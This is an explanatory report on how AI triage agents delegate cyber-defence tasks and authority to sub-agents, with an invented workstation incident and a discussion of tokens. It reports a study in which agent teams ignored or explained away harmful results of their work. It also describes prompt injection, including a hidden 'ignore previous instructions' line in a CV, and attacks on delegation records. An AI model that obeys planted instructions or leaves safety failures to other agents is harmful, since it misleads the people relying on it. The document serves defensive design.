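# Delegation among AI agents in automated cyber defence

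## Background on security response, AI agents and permissions

Automated security response is the use of software to contain a cyber attack without waiting for a person to carry out every step. In an older, simpler form, a program detects activity that matches one of its rules and cuts a machine off the network. In a newer form, an AI agent called the *triage agent* reads the alert, works out what has probably happened and assigns the resulting tasks to other AI agents, called *sub-agents*. Each sub-agent needs some authority over the company's machines, accounts or records to do its task, and somebody has to decide how much authority to give it.

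### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to those it finds. No single standard describes its work, but *AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a design for running such a centre with AI agents, divides the work into four phases drawn from commonly used frameworks.

Security response starts with monitoring and triage. Sensors on machines and on the network report a constant stream of events, and analysts sort through the resulting alerts. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer, even a login or a software update. An incident is an event that puts information or a system in actual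 or imminent danger without lawful authority, or that breaks security law or policy. During triage, someone checks that an incident really has occurred, then estimates how severe and urgent it is.

Analysts then investigate by reconstructing the order of events, running suspicious files in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), looking up the affected machines in the company's inventory and searching for the root cause. Nelson and colleagues advise them to look for signs of the attacker on other likely targets too, because a team that examines only the machine in the alert can miss ongoing parts of the incident elsewhere.

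In the response phase, containment stops the incident from spreading, and eradication removes what the attacker left behind, for instance by deleting malicious software or disabling a breached account. *Quarantine*, a form of containment, cuts off a machine, file or account while the investigation goes on. It is usually temporary, and NIST advises teams to consider how long a containment measure will last when choosing one. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks. Some teams deliberately delay containment to watch the attacker and gather more evidence. NIST warns that this can be dangerous because the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems.

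In the last phase of the cycle, reporting, the team records what happened, shares what it has learned about the attacker and updates its detection rules. In practice the phases overlap. A team may quarantine a machine on little evidence and do most of the investigating afterwards, which is roughly what happens in the invented incident below.

### The tools

Many alerts begin in a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM gathers logs from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and raises an alert when something looks unusual. If a company has twelve servers that manage logins but collects logs from only ten, the SIEM has a blind spot for anything that happens on the other two. Badly tuned rules can also raise so many false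 alarms that staff miss the real ones.

Endpoint software runs on individual workstations and servers. Microsoft's version lets a defender scan a machine, restrict which programs run on it, collect a package of evidence from it or isolate it. Isolation blocks the machine's network traffic but keeps its connection to the security service open, so defenders can still manage the machine and release it later. Microsoft has also automated isolation, for one affected workstation at a time and with a time limit. In a case Microsoft describes at one of its customers, the direct-selling company QNET, 128 seconds passed between the first detection and the completed isolation. By the published timeline, deciding that the attack was real and choosing a response took 102 seconds, and isolating the machine took the other 26.

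The identity system holds the organisation's accounts and controls who can log in to what. Disabling an account shuts out anyone who tries to use it, including an intruder with a stolen password, but does little to stop malicious code already running on a workstation. If only the workstation is isolated, the intruder may still be able to use the password from another machine. Microsoft therefore advises using the two measures together.

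Older response software, known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), ties these tools to fixed procedures called *playbooks*, which set out the actions to take when a given kind of event occurs. A playbook might quarantine a system, block some network traffic or revoke a credential. This automation can go wrong even without AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a poorly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack, isolate healthy systems and disrupt the services that depend on them.

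The argument for adding AI agents is that playbooks are rigid. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a suspected data theft. An analyst searches the central logs for odd traffic, checks which programs were running on the machine, looks up the addresses they contacted and then finds out how important the machine is to the business. Each finding affects what the analyst checks next, so nobody can write out the whole investigation in advance. Speed also matters, because some attackers now cross a network in under half an hour. But Mitra and colleagues argue that blocking an address or isolating a machine needs deterministic execution, meaning software that does the same thing every time. On that view, AI should choose the action and ordinary software should carry it out.

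### AI agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The agents in this report run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response, whereas an *AI agent* runs the model in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as observing the current state, picking an action, carrying it out, reasoning over the result and repeating these steps until it has finished. The review covers 100 papers and found that researchers use "agent" loosely, for anything from a single model with a tool to a team of models with separate roles.

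A language model can only produce text, so it acts through *tool calls*. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a tool call as text that names an operation and gives its parameters. To isolate a workstation, the model might write the operation "isolate machine" with the parameters "W-17" and "30 minutes". Software outside the model sends the request to the right system, then adds the result to the text from which the model works. Another program can refuse the request before it is carried out. The sequence of calls depends on what the model reads along the way, so it is not fixed beforehand.

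A *sub-agent* is an agent that carries out a task given to it by another agent. It may run on the same model as its coordinator, with different instructions, tools and permissions. Sub-agents can delegate work to other sub-agents, and some systems create new ones without human involvement. Six national cyber agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that operators cannot always see when this happens.

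In a *prompt injection* attack, the attacker places text in material the model reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may well follow the hidden instruction, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, and nothing inside the model firmly separates instructions from text that is only there to be read.

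Databases once had a similar weakness, in which a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers learned to fix this by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix, since all they do is predict the next piece of text. Developers can mark outside material as data, or train models to give their real instructions priority. Both make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

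Security work is unusually exposed to planted instructions. A triage agent has to read files, emails and logs as evidence, and attackers wrote some of that text. Even the name an intruder gives a file may be text that the agent later reads. According to Muruaga, the damage then depends on what the agent has the authority to do. A planted instruction might trick an agent into emailing confidential documents to outsiders, but only if the agent has a way to contact them.

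### Permission, scope, token and least privilege

A *permission* is a rule that lets a particular person or program do a particular thing, such as reading the logs or disabling an account. An agent's *scope* is everything its permissions together allow it to do, including which resources it may act on and for how long. "Isolate W-17 for 30 minutes" describes a scope with one action, one resource and one time limit.

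Muruaga writes scope more formally, as

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources the agent may touch and A is the set of action types it may use. D is the set of data classes open to it, which might include ordinary system logs and leave out personnel files. X lists the pairs of actions that it must not combine, even when each is allowed alone. Time does not appear in the formula. It does appear in the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, who want organisations to limit every entitlement to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that a job needs.

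When an agent calls a service, it usually has to prove what it may do. A *token* is a digital credential that serves this purpose. The common token formats record much the same decision, which Muruaga describes as whether this client may act for this user against this resource. That decision is made when the token is issued, so a token that allows its holder to read documents and send email still allows the holder to email a stranger just after reading something confidential. Tokens are also worth stealing, and the six agencies point out that organisations make theft easier when they leave a token unchanged for long periods or share it among several agents.

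*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the minimum access its role requires. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. For agents, they recommend issuing short-lived credentials that expire with the job, setting privileges afresh for each sub-task and withdrawing any extra rights as soon as the sub-task ends.

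The principle is awkward to apply to a triage agent because nobody knows in advance which machine an attacker will reach. An agent permitted to isolate only ten chosen workstations could not isolate an eleventh if the attack started there. The triage agent therefore needs a broad scope, even though most of the tasks it delegates are narrow. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet bounded their authority.

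### An invented incident

The company, agents and attack in this example are invented. The company has 1,200 workstations and 60 servers. One workstation, W-17, contacts a known malicious server. The central log system raises an alert, which goes to the triage agent.

The triage agent may read all logs, isolate any machine and disable any account without administrator rights. It works with three sub-agents. The isolation sub-agent disconnects machines from the network through the endpoint software, the account sub-agent works through the identity system, and the evidence sub-agent collects logs and files for the investigation.

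A single contact with a malicious server is weak evidence of an intrusion. An intruder's program on W-17 may be communicating with the server, or an employee may have clicked a link that did no harm. The intended task is therefore limited to isolating W-17 for 30 minutes while someone finds out which happened. If the alert is false, one person loses half an hour of work.

The triage agent has far more authority than that task requires. It can isolate any of 1,260 machines, with no time limit. Suppose the isolation sub-agent receives the instruction "isolate W-17 for 30 minutes" together with a copy of all the triage agent's permissions. The instruction is only text in the sub-agent's prompt, so it doesn't limit those permissions. If the sub-agent misreads the machine's name, or finds a planted line that names a different one, it could isolate a server instead. Mitra and colleagues note that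 isolating a database server may halt critical business services. The evidence sub-agent needs only the records of W-17 but might be able to read every log in the company. The account sub-agent has no part in the intended task, yet it may still be able to disable accounts.

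## How a triage agent divides an incident among sub-agents

A triage agent works in rounds. It reads the alert, forms a hypothesis about what happened, lists the tasks, assigns each one to a sub-agent and waits for results. Then it closes the case, starts another round or passes the case to a person. The results depend heavily on what it writes in each task description, because the sub-agent usually has no other information about the case.

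### From the alert to a list of tasks

Running a language model on every event would be slow and expensive, so a cheaper filter often comes first. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecom company Orange, describes one used there in *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), published by the open-source software foundation CNCF. A small statistical model scores each sample of activity on 17 measurements within microseconds, and only unusual samples go to the AI agents.

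Suppose W-17's contact with the malicious server has passed a filter like that. The triage agent has two hypotheses, that an intruder's program caused the contact or that a harmless click did. Hypotheses at this stage are often incomplete. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, trained a model to work out from alerts which steps an attacker had taken. In the simplest of their three test attacks, 78% of the steps it named were real, but it found only half of the steps the attacker had taken. When they replayed the guessed attack in a copy of the network and let the model revise its answer once, the share it found rose to 60%. Oddly, it did best on the most advanced attack, where it found every step.

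The triage agent next lists the tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a theoretical framework from Google DeepMind, proposes contract-first decomposition, a rule that an agent should delegate a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too vague or would take too much work to check, the agent should split the task further. "Find out whether W-17 is compromised" fails this test, so the triage agent should split it into narrower tasks, such as "List the programs on W-17 that contacted the server". It can check the answer to that task against the machine's own records.

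Some steps aren't worth delegating, because writing, negotiating and checking a handoff can take more effort than a short, routine, low-risk job is worth. For example, the triage agent can search the central logs itself to see whether any other machine contacted the same server.

That leaves two tasks for the first round. The isolation sub-agent isolates W-17, and the evidence sub-agent collects the machine's records. They can work at the same time because an isolated machine stays connected to the security service. The account sub-agent gets no task unless the evidence suggests a stolen password.

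A fixed list is enough for choosing between three sub-agents with separate jobs. Tomašev and colleagues describe a market in which agents bid for tasks and show digital certificates of their skills, but a company that runs all its own agents has little use for one. Narrow job descriptions matter more. In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, a longer account of what appears to be the same Orange system, Berroubache asks that each agent's instructions, tools, output format and escalation rules fit on a single page; an agent that needs more should be split in two.

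### The task message for W-17

Tomašev and colleagues list what a delegating agent should specify: the role, the limits on resources, how often to report progress and what proof of competence the recipient must show. They would also settle in advance who monitors the work, how to verify the result and how much freedom the recipient has. An agent with an *atomic* task follows a strict specification. An agent with an *open-ended* one may set its own sub-goals and even delegate parts of the work. Isolating a workstation should be atomic, and the message might look like this:

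| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case and task | Incident 4471, task 1, from the triage agent to the isolation sub-agent |
| Target | Workstation W-17, given by inventory number as well as by name |
| Permitted action | Isolate W-17 and later release it. No other machine, no other action, no passing the task on |
| Expiry | 14:35, which is 30 minutes after sending. W-17 then returns to the network unless the triage agent renews the task |
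| Reason | One contact with a known malicious server at 14:02. Cause unknown |
| Evidence | Links to the alert and to W-17's inventory record |
| Success test | The endpoint service lists W-17 as isolated and still receives its status signal |
| Report | At once on success or failure, and again on release. Include any reason to think the isolation is a mistake |

The expiry time limits both the quarantine and the task. If the message gets stuck in a queue and arrives at 14:40, after the expiry time, the sub-agent should do nothing. The inventory number guards against a misread name.

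For the success test, the triage agent should query the endpoint service directly, because that service holds a record of W-17's actual state. A sub-agent's statement that it has isolated the machine is only text from a language model. Berroubache's sample message for Orange sets a stricter test, in which a sub-agent must write a detection rule within 90 seconds, supply test cases and keep false alarms to at most 0.5%. Ordinary software can check all of these requirements.

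The row for the permitted action is still only text, and the sub-agent's token may allow more.

### What a summary leaves out

A triage agent could also write a shorter message: "W-17 is compromised. Isolate it." This treats one suspicious contact as proof of compromise. It also leaves out the harmless explanation, and so the reason for stopping after 30 minutes.

The summary may also omit facts that the triage agent didn't recognise as important. Suppose that, according to the inventory record, the finance team uses W-17 to send payments at 14:30. A sub-agent with a link to the record could report the conflict before disconnecting the machine, but one with only the summary wouldn't know about the payments.

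The same loss occurs in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025), which uses a chain of prompts to diagnose a failing login service. One prompt gives the model the error rates and the record of a recent software release, and the model names a cause. The next prompt asks for a repair plan. As printed in the paper, this second prompt includes the stated cause but none of the measurements behind it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the planning step has no information that could reveal the error.

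A sub-agent is also unlikely to question an unclear instruction. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation research, where it describes a gap in rank or experience wide enough to interfere with communication. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and gives an underspecified instruction, which the junior person hesitates to question. Language models may behave similarly, because training inclines them to follow instructions and to agree with whoever gives them.

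Orange sends links. Its sample message contains the addresses of an inventory record and of recent detections, and the sub-agent fetches the current versions when it needs them. This keeps the message small and lets the system check at each fetch whether the sub-agent may read that record. But the sub-agent needs permission to read more, and an attacker may have written some of what it reads.

Another option is to pass on the uncertainty as a number. Gao and colleagues ask their model several times what state a machine is in and use the frequency of each answer as its probability. If the model answers seven times out of ten that the attack on W-17 has been contained, the next step uses 0.7 instead of a plain yes. But a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so the number may reflect the model's consistency more than its accuracy.

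### Results, closing and escalation

At 14:06 the isolation sub-agent reports success, and the triage agent confirms it with the endpoint service. The evidence sub-agent reports at 14:20. If a browser opened the address from a link in an email and nothing else ran, the triage agent releases W-17 and closes the case. If an unknown program contacted the address, the triage agent revises its hypothesis and begins a second round. It may then give the account sub-agent its first task, and a human analyst should probably see the case.

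If no evidence has arrived by 14:35, releasing W-17 might let an intruder back onto the network, but renewing the quarantine automatically would make the time limit meaningless. The company has to choose a default beforehand. Under the message above, W-17 returns to the network, which is defensible after a single weak alert but a poor choice after strong evidence of an attack.

Orange's design separates proposing an action from carrying it out. In an example described by InfoQ, the triage agent detects an unfamiliar signalling pattern in the mobile network and assigns two tasks at once. One sub-agent writes a rule that would have caught the pattern earlier. Another assumes the pattern is malicious and proposes a containment measure. A reviewer agent checks both proposals against written rules. If either fails, the case goes to an analyst with the agents' reasoning attached.

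Every message in such a case carries a tracking number. During development, Berroubache's team used it to take a colleague through one automated decision from start to finish. This took about fifteen minutes, according to CNCF, and Berroubache estimates it would have taken a day without the number. In hindsight, Berroubache would also add a second reviewer to check afterwards whether the action had its intended effect.

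### Central coordination or direct contact

In the W-17 example, every task and result passes through the triage agent. Sub-agents could also deal directly with each other. If the evidence sub-agent found a stolen password in W-17's records, it could ask the account sub-agent to disable the account at once. This saves a step, and the response can continue if the triage agent fails. But the triage agent may not learn of the request, and then no single agent has all the information about the incident.

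The number of channels also grows faster when sub-agents can all contact each other. With *n* sub-agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels between them, compared with 2*n* if they contact only the coordinator. For three sub-agents, both arrangements have six channels, so using a coordinator doesn't reduce the number at the invented company. For ten sub-agents, the totals are 90 and 20.

Mitra and colleagues chose central coordination for AgenticCyOps for two reasons. Security response mostly runs in sequence, so something has to keep track of the incident as it moves from one phase to the next. Direct contact between agents also gives an attacker who controls one agent a way to reach the others without passing a central check. However, central coordination creates a single point of failure, as they acknowledge, since an attacker who takes over the coordinator controls the central checks.

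Their coordinator, the *host*, is the response platform itself. It plans the work, passes tasks to four agents and controls which tools they can reach. Each agent handles one phase:

- Monitor sorts alerts, using four tools such as endpoint sensors.
- Analyze investigates, using three tools including a sandbox and a log search.
- Admin contains and removes the threat, using five tools including the firewall and the identity system.
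- Report writes up the case and updates the rules, using another four.

This division is coarser than the one in the invented company. The Admin agent has access to both the endpoint protection and the identity system, so an agent sent to isolate W-17 could also reach employees' accounts. However, the design allows each phase to be divided further among child agents with one tool each.

Mitra and colleagues estimated the benefit by counting *trust boundaries*, places where one component accepts input from another without independently checking it. They compared their design with a *flat* one, in which all four agents can use all 16 tools, open all 12 data stores and contact each other freely.

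| Type of boundary | Flat design | AgenticCyOps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to tool | 64 | 16 |
| Tool response to agent | 64 | 16 |
| Agent to data store | 48 | 16 |
| Agent to agent | 12 | 4 |
| Outside feed to data store | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 56 |

That is a reduction of 72%, and they add that each of the remaining 56 has at least one active check. The figure needs some caution because a flat design is about the most permissive system anyone could build, so almost any division of tools would look good beside it. Some of the reduction comes from merging, since twelve outside feeds still supply the system but most now share a few filtered paths. The count also leaves out the host's connections to the four agents. Adding one in each direction for each agent would make the total 64 and the reduction 68%.

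The list of permitted handoffs may also be too simple. Work goes from Monitor to Analyze to Admin to Report, then back to Monitor. The list has no handoff from Admin back to Analyze, although a team that quarantines first and investigates afterwards would need one constantly. The count gives a boundary around the reporting dashboard the same weight as one around the firewall. Mitra and colleagues analyzed a diagram and did not attack a running system or measure how much time the extra checks would add.

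### Whether several agents do better than one

Drammeh reports the most striking result in favour of dividing the work. In one condition, a model received a single prompt to diagnose a login failure, plan a repair and assess the risks. In the other, each job had its own prompt, and ordinary software combined the answers. Only 2 of 115 single-prompt runs gave what Drammeh counts as an actionable recommendation, compared with all 116 three-prompt runs. Both methods took about 40 seconds.

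The scoring explains a good deal of this. Drammeh calculates quality as

Q = 0.40V + 0.30S + 0.30C

where V is the share of proposed actions that are technically possible, S is how specific they are, and C is how many words they share with the known solution. Anything above 0.5 counts as actionable. Both conditions scored a perfect 1 for V, which gave each of them 0.40 to start with. The single prompt averaged 0.403, so its advice was possible but hopelessly vague. The three prompts scored 0.692, mostly by naming commands and version numbers.

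But the planning prompt in the three-prompt version requests exactly those things: commands, version numbers and configuration settings. The single prompt requests only commands. The correct repair was to return to version 2.3.0, and in the prompts as Drammeh prints them, that number appears in the risk assessor's prompt but not in the single prompt. The three-prompt runs also all earned exactly the same score, which is strange for a model set to vary its wording and makes the 116 runs look more like one run repeated.

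The test covered one faulty software release, with no attacker, and used a model with about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each "agent" was a single call to that model, without tools or permissions of its own. Drammeh attributes the gain partly to shorter, more focused prompts and expects it to shrink with better models. The result is decent evidence for giving a weak model one clear question at a time, but it is little evidence about how teams of agents perform.

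Gao and colleagues tested something closer to a real response, using a network of 33 connected components and attacks that moved through it in several stages. An inference agent reconstructs the attack, a planning agent proposes recovery actions, and an execution agent turns those actions into commands. The system first tries the commands in a *digital twin*, a working copy of the network, and rejects any plan that fails there. The whole evaluation, including the final recovery, took place in the twin.

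A separate planner decides which machine to repair next. It estimates the cost of repairing machine *k* as

cost = (number of other machines still waiting) × (time to repair *k*)

and looks a few repairs ahead for the cheapest order. Take three machines that need 10, 20 and 60 minutes. Repairing the quickest first costs 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 40 minutes of waiting, and repairing the slowest first, then the 20-minute one, costs 2 × 60 + 1 × 20 = 140. The formula gives all machines equal weight, so a database server and a spare laptop count the same.

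The baselines were three large general models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Attack | Success, Gao and colleagues | Success, best baseline | Planning time, Gao and colleagues | Planning time, fastest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 29 min |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 min | 71 min |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 min | 77 min |

The gain in success is large, but its source is unclear. The system differs from the baselines in having models trained on about 68,000 past incidents, an explicit planning method and a twin in which to test its plans. Gao and colleagues did not test a single agent with all of these, so they can't say how much the division into several agents contributed. Eighty minutes of planning may be acceptable for rebuilding a network after an attack, but W-17's whole quarantine lasts only 30 minutes.

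Orange's figures come from the field and are even harder to interpret. InfoQ reports that the average times to detect and to respond to an incident each fell by about 40%, and that the human work behind a new detection rule fell from roughly three hours to fifteen minutes. The baseline was the operator's previous system, measured on the same classes of incident with internal data. Berroubache doesn't describe that system or separate the agents' effect from that of the statistical filter. It is also unclear how far the system is in use, since InfoQ presents it as a production system, whereas CNCF described the platform in June 2026 as still in development, with its rollout under way.

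All three evaluations measure results or speed. As Nie and colleagues point out, success at the final task does not show whether an agent stayed within its scope. A responder could recover 90% of its machines while using far more authority than the job required.

### Who checks the whole response

Dividing the work can also leave a gap between the parts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, using two programming tasks, ten consulting tasks and five Anthropic models. None of the tasks concerned cyber defence, but the programming team resembled a triage agent and its sub-agents. A manager split the job into eight pieces and gave each to a coding agent that could not contact the others.

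One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Srinivasan and colleagues made these goals incompatible on purpose. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

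With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most about 5 points for the two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent on the same task to check the finished system for safety failures. When they found a harmful result, they were less likely to step in and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

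Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work. In the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety wasn't enough, and neither was requiring coders to take any concern to the manager. That last result is directly relevant to automated security response, where sub-agents would naturally send problems up to the triage agent.

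Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder served as safety lead, responsible for the final result and allowed to change any file. With both measures in place, the teams returned to the level of a single agent across the models tested. A safety lead without the document helped with three models but gave uneven results with the other two, and the document alone made only a modest, inconsistent difference.

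The W-17 response could fail in the same way. The isolation sub-agent can pass its success test and the evidence sub-agent can deliver a complete set of files while a stolen password keeps working elsewhere, because neither was assigned to look for one. The success test in the message shows only that W-17 is offline, not that taking it offline stopped the attack. Tomašev and colleagues warn that longer delegation chains make this problem worse, since each agent may pass along any instruction that breaks no obvious rule. They want agents to stop and question a request that seems permissible but doesn't fit the situation.

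Following the sepsis result, the company would write down what the response as a whole must achieve and name one agent or person to check that it does. The safety lead in the experiment could change anything, but a security agent with the same authority would hold the broad power that least privilege is meant to prevent. A lead that could read the whole case and halt any action, but not start one, might be a reasonable compromise. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only a lead that could make changes itself, so whether the weaker version would work is unknown.

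## How authority passes from one agent to the next

Before the endpoint service isolates W-17, it checks the credential sent with the request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a valid credential doesn't prove that the right person authorised this particular action. The isolation sub-agent may have received its credential from the triage agent or may have had one from the start, and the two cases carry different risks.

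### Passing authority on, or asking an agent that has it

Suppose first that the triage agent passes on part of its own authority by giving the isolation sub-agent a token made from its own. The triage agent must then hold every power that any of its sub-agents will need, and whoever takes it over gets all of them. If the company adds a sub-agent for the firewall, it must first give the triage agent power over the firewall, even though the triage agent will never change a firewall rule itself. However, the sub-agents need no authority between incidents. For example, the isolation sub-agent gets a token for W-17 at 14:05 that no longer works by 14:35.

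Alternatively, the triage agent sends only a request to an isolation sub-agent, which holds its own authority. The triage agent then needs no token for the endpoint service, so a thief who copied its credentials could not use them there. But the triage agent can still cause isolations by requesting them, and the sub-agent now needs the broad scope, over all 1,260 machines and around the clock. If a planted instruction leads the triage agent to request the isolation of a database server, the sub-agent's token allows it. The sub-agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

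Asking a sub-agent to act is therefore safer only if the sub-agent, or software in front of it, checks each request. Either one could accept isolation requests only from the triage agent, refuse requests to isolate servers, and stop after three isolations in an hour.

The company will probably need both arrangements. Its triage agent is allowed to read logs but not to copy files from a workstation, so it can't give another agent permission to copy them. The evidence sub-agent has to have that permission already.

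Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a custodian program, rather than an AI agent, holds the credentials. A user approves an exact description of an operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the matching operation, so the agent never has a reusable credential to leak.

### Shared accounts and impersonation

The crudest way to give a sub-agent access is a *shared service account*, a single login that several programs use. Every agent sends the same key, and the endpoint service checks that the key is genuine and grants the sender all the account's rights. Both the isolation sub-agent and the evidence sub-agent could then isolate any machine in the company. The service's log records only the account's name, so it doesn't show which agent cut off W-17.

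Sharing credentials seems to be common among agents. *Delegation Without Escalation* cites two vendors' reports from 2026. One, an audit of thirty popular open-source agent projects, found that 93% used keys with no limit on scope. The other found that 45.6% of teams relied on shared credentials when one agent logged in to another. Vendors have an interest in finding such problems, so these figures are only a rough guide.

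With *impersonation*, the sub-agent gets a token that identifies it as someone else. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as an arrangement in which the service can't tell the two parties apart within the rights the token covers. For example, an issuing server could give the isolation sub-agent a token in the triage agent's name. The endpoint service would check the token and record that the triage agent had isolated W-17.

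The server can limit an impersonation token to one machine or half an hour, but the log still attributes the sub-agent's actions to the triage agent. If the sub-agent isolates the wrong machine, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the order was wrong or the sub-agent misread it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that agents should instead remain identifiable as themselves and prove what someone delegated to them.

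### Token Exchange and its record of who acted

OAuth is the usual web standard for giving a program limited access to an account or service. An *authorization server* issues tokens that other services accept. Token Exchange adds to OAuth a way to trade one token for another, which may grant narrower access and may name more than one party.

Suppose the security manager has put the triage agent in charge of alerts. The exchange for W-17 could then use these fields:

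| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject token | Represents the security manager, for whom the agents work |
| Actor token (optional) | Identifies the isolation sub-agent |
| Audience | The endpoint service |
| Scope | Isolate and release W-17 |

The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its policy. It then returns a new token, normally with a set lifetime, which is 1,800 seconds in this example. If the granted scope differs from the one requested, the server must include the granted scope in its response. The endpoint service checks the new token when the sub-agent uses it.

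The request needs careful wording because every scope in it applies to every service it names. An agent that wants to read the log store and change settings at the endpoint service might ask for "read" and "change" at both. It would then be asking for four rights, including the right to change the logs.

The triage agent should also make the exchange itself and pass only the resulting token to the isolation sub-agent. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a server receives a user's token and exchanges it for a one-minute token to use at a second service. If the isolation sub-agent worked this way, it would first have to receive the triage agent's broad token.

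The new token can record the acting parties in a field called `act`. Another `act` inside it records the previous party:

```
{
  "sub":   "security manager",
  "aud":   "endpoint service",
  "scope": "isolate:W-17 release:W-17",
  "exp":   "14:35",
  "act":   { "sub": "isolation sub-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "triage agent" } }
}
```

Read from the outside in, the example token shows that the isolation sub-agent is acting now, the triage agent acted before it, and both work for the security manager. A real token would give the expiry time as a number of seconds. A second field, `may_act`, identifies who may act for whom, but doesn't limit how much that actor may do. If the subject token names the isolation sub-agent in this field, the authorization server can refuse an exchange requested by the evidence sub-agent.

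None of this makes the new token narrower than the old one. Suppose the triage agent's token covers only workstations, but a lax policy lets the token-issuing server give the sub-agent a token for both workstations and servers. The `act` record would be accurate, yet the sub-agent would have more access than the triage agent. Under the standard, earlier actors are recorded for information only, and services aren't meant to base access decisions on them. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, lists this lack of enforced narrowing among the gaps it aims to fill.

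The record may also be false. In February 2026 a message to the IETF's OAuth mailing list disclosed an attack called *chain splicing*. An intruder who controls a sub-agent that has worked on two incidents could submit the subject token from one and an actor token from the other. Both are genuine, so a server that doesn't check whether they belong together signs a new token recording a handoff that never took place. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* traces the weakness to the token format, in which the nested `act` entries are plain data with no separate signature for each step.

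### Tokens that a holder can restrict

A server's signature covers the whole of an ordinary signed token, so the triage agent can't add "W-17 only" to its own token without making it invalid. It has to ask the server for a narrower token. Macaroons, a kind of token designed by researchers at Google and two universities, let the agent add the restriction itself.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for a go-between to give a client limited access to a service. The go-between can make the requests itself, which amounts to asking the holder. It can have the service issue a new, restricted credential, much as in Token Exchange. Or it can make a restricted credential from its own credential, without contacting anyone.

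A macaroon does this with HMAC, a keyed hash. This function takes a secret key and some text and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The service that will eventually receive the requests keeps a secret root key *K*. It writes an identifier into the token and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

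Each added restriction, called a *caveat*, produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. In the W-17 case, there are two handoffs, from the security manager to the triage agent and from the triage agent to the isolation sub-agent:

| Who adds it | Text added | New signature |
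|---|---|---|
| Endpoint service, for the manager | Identifier "response-88" | s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Manager, for the triage agent | Action is isolate or release | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, this text) |
| Triage agent, for the sub-agent | Machine is W-17 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, this text) |
| Triage agent, for the sub-agent | Isolation ends by 14:35 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, this text) |
| Triage agent, for the sub-agent | Request arrives before 14:35 | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, this text) |

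The isolation sub-agent receives the identifier, the four caveats and s₄. When it sends a request, the endpoint service uses the identifier to find *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₄. Then it checks every caveat against the request. If the sub-agent has misread the name and asks to isolate W-71, the signature is correct but the second caveat fails, so the service refuses the request.

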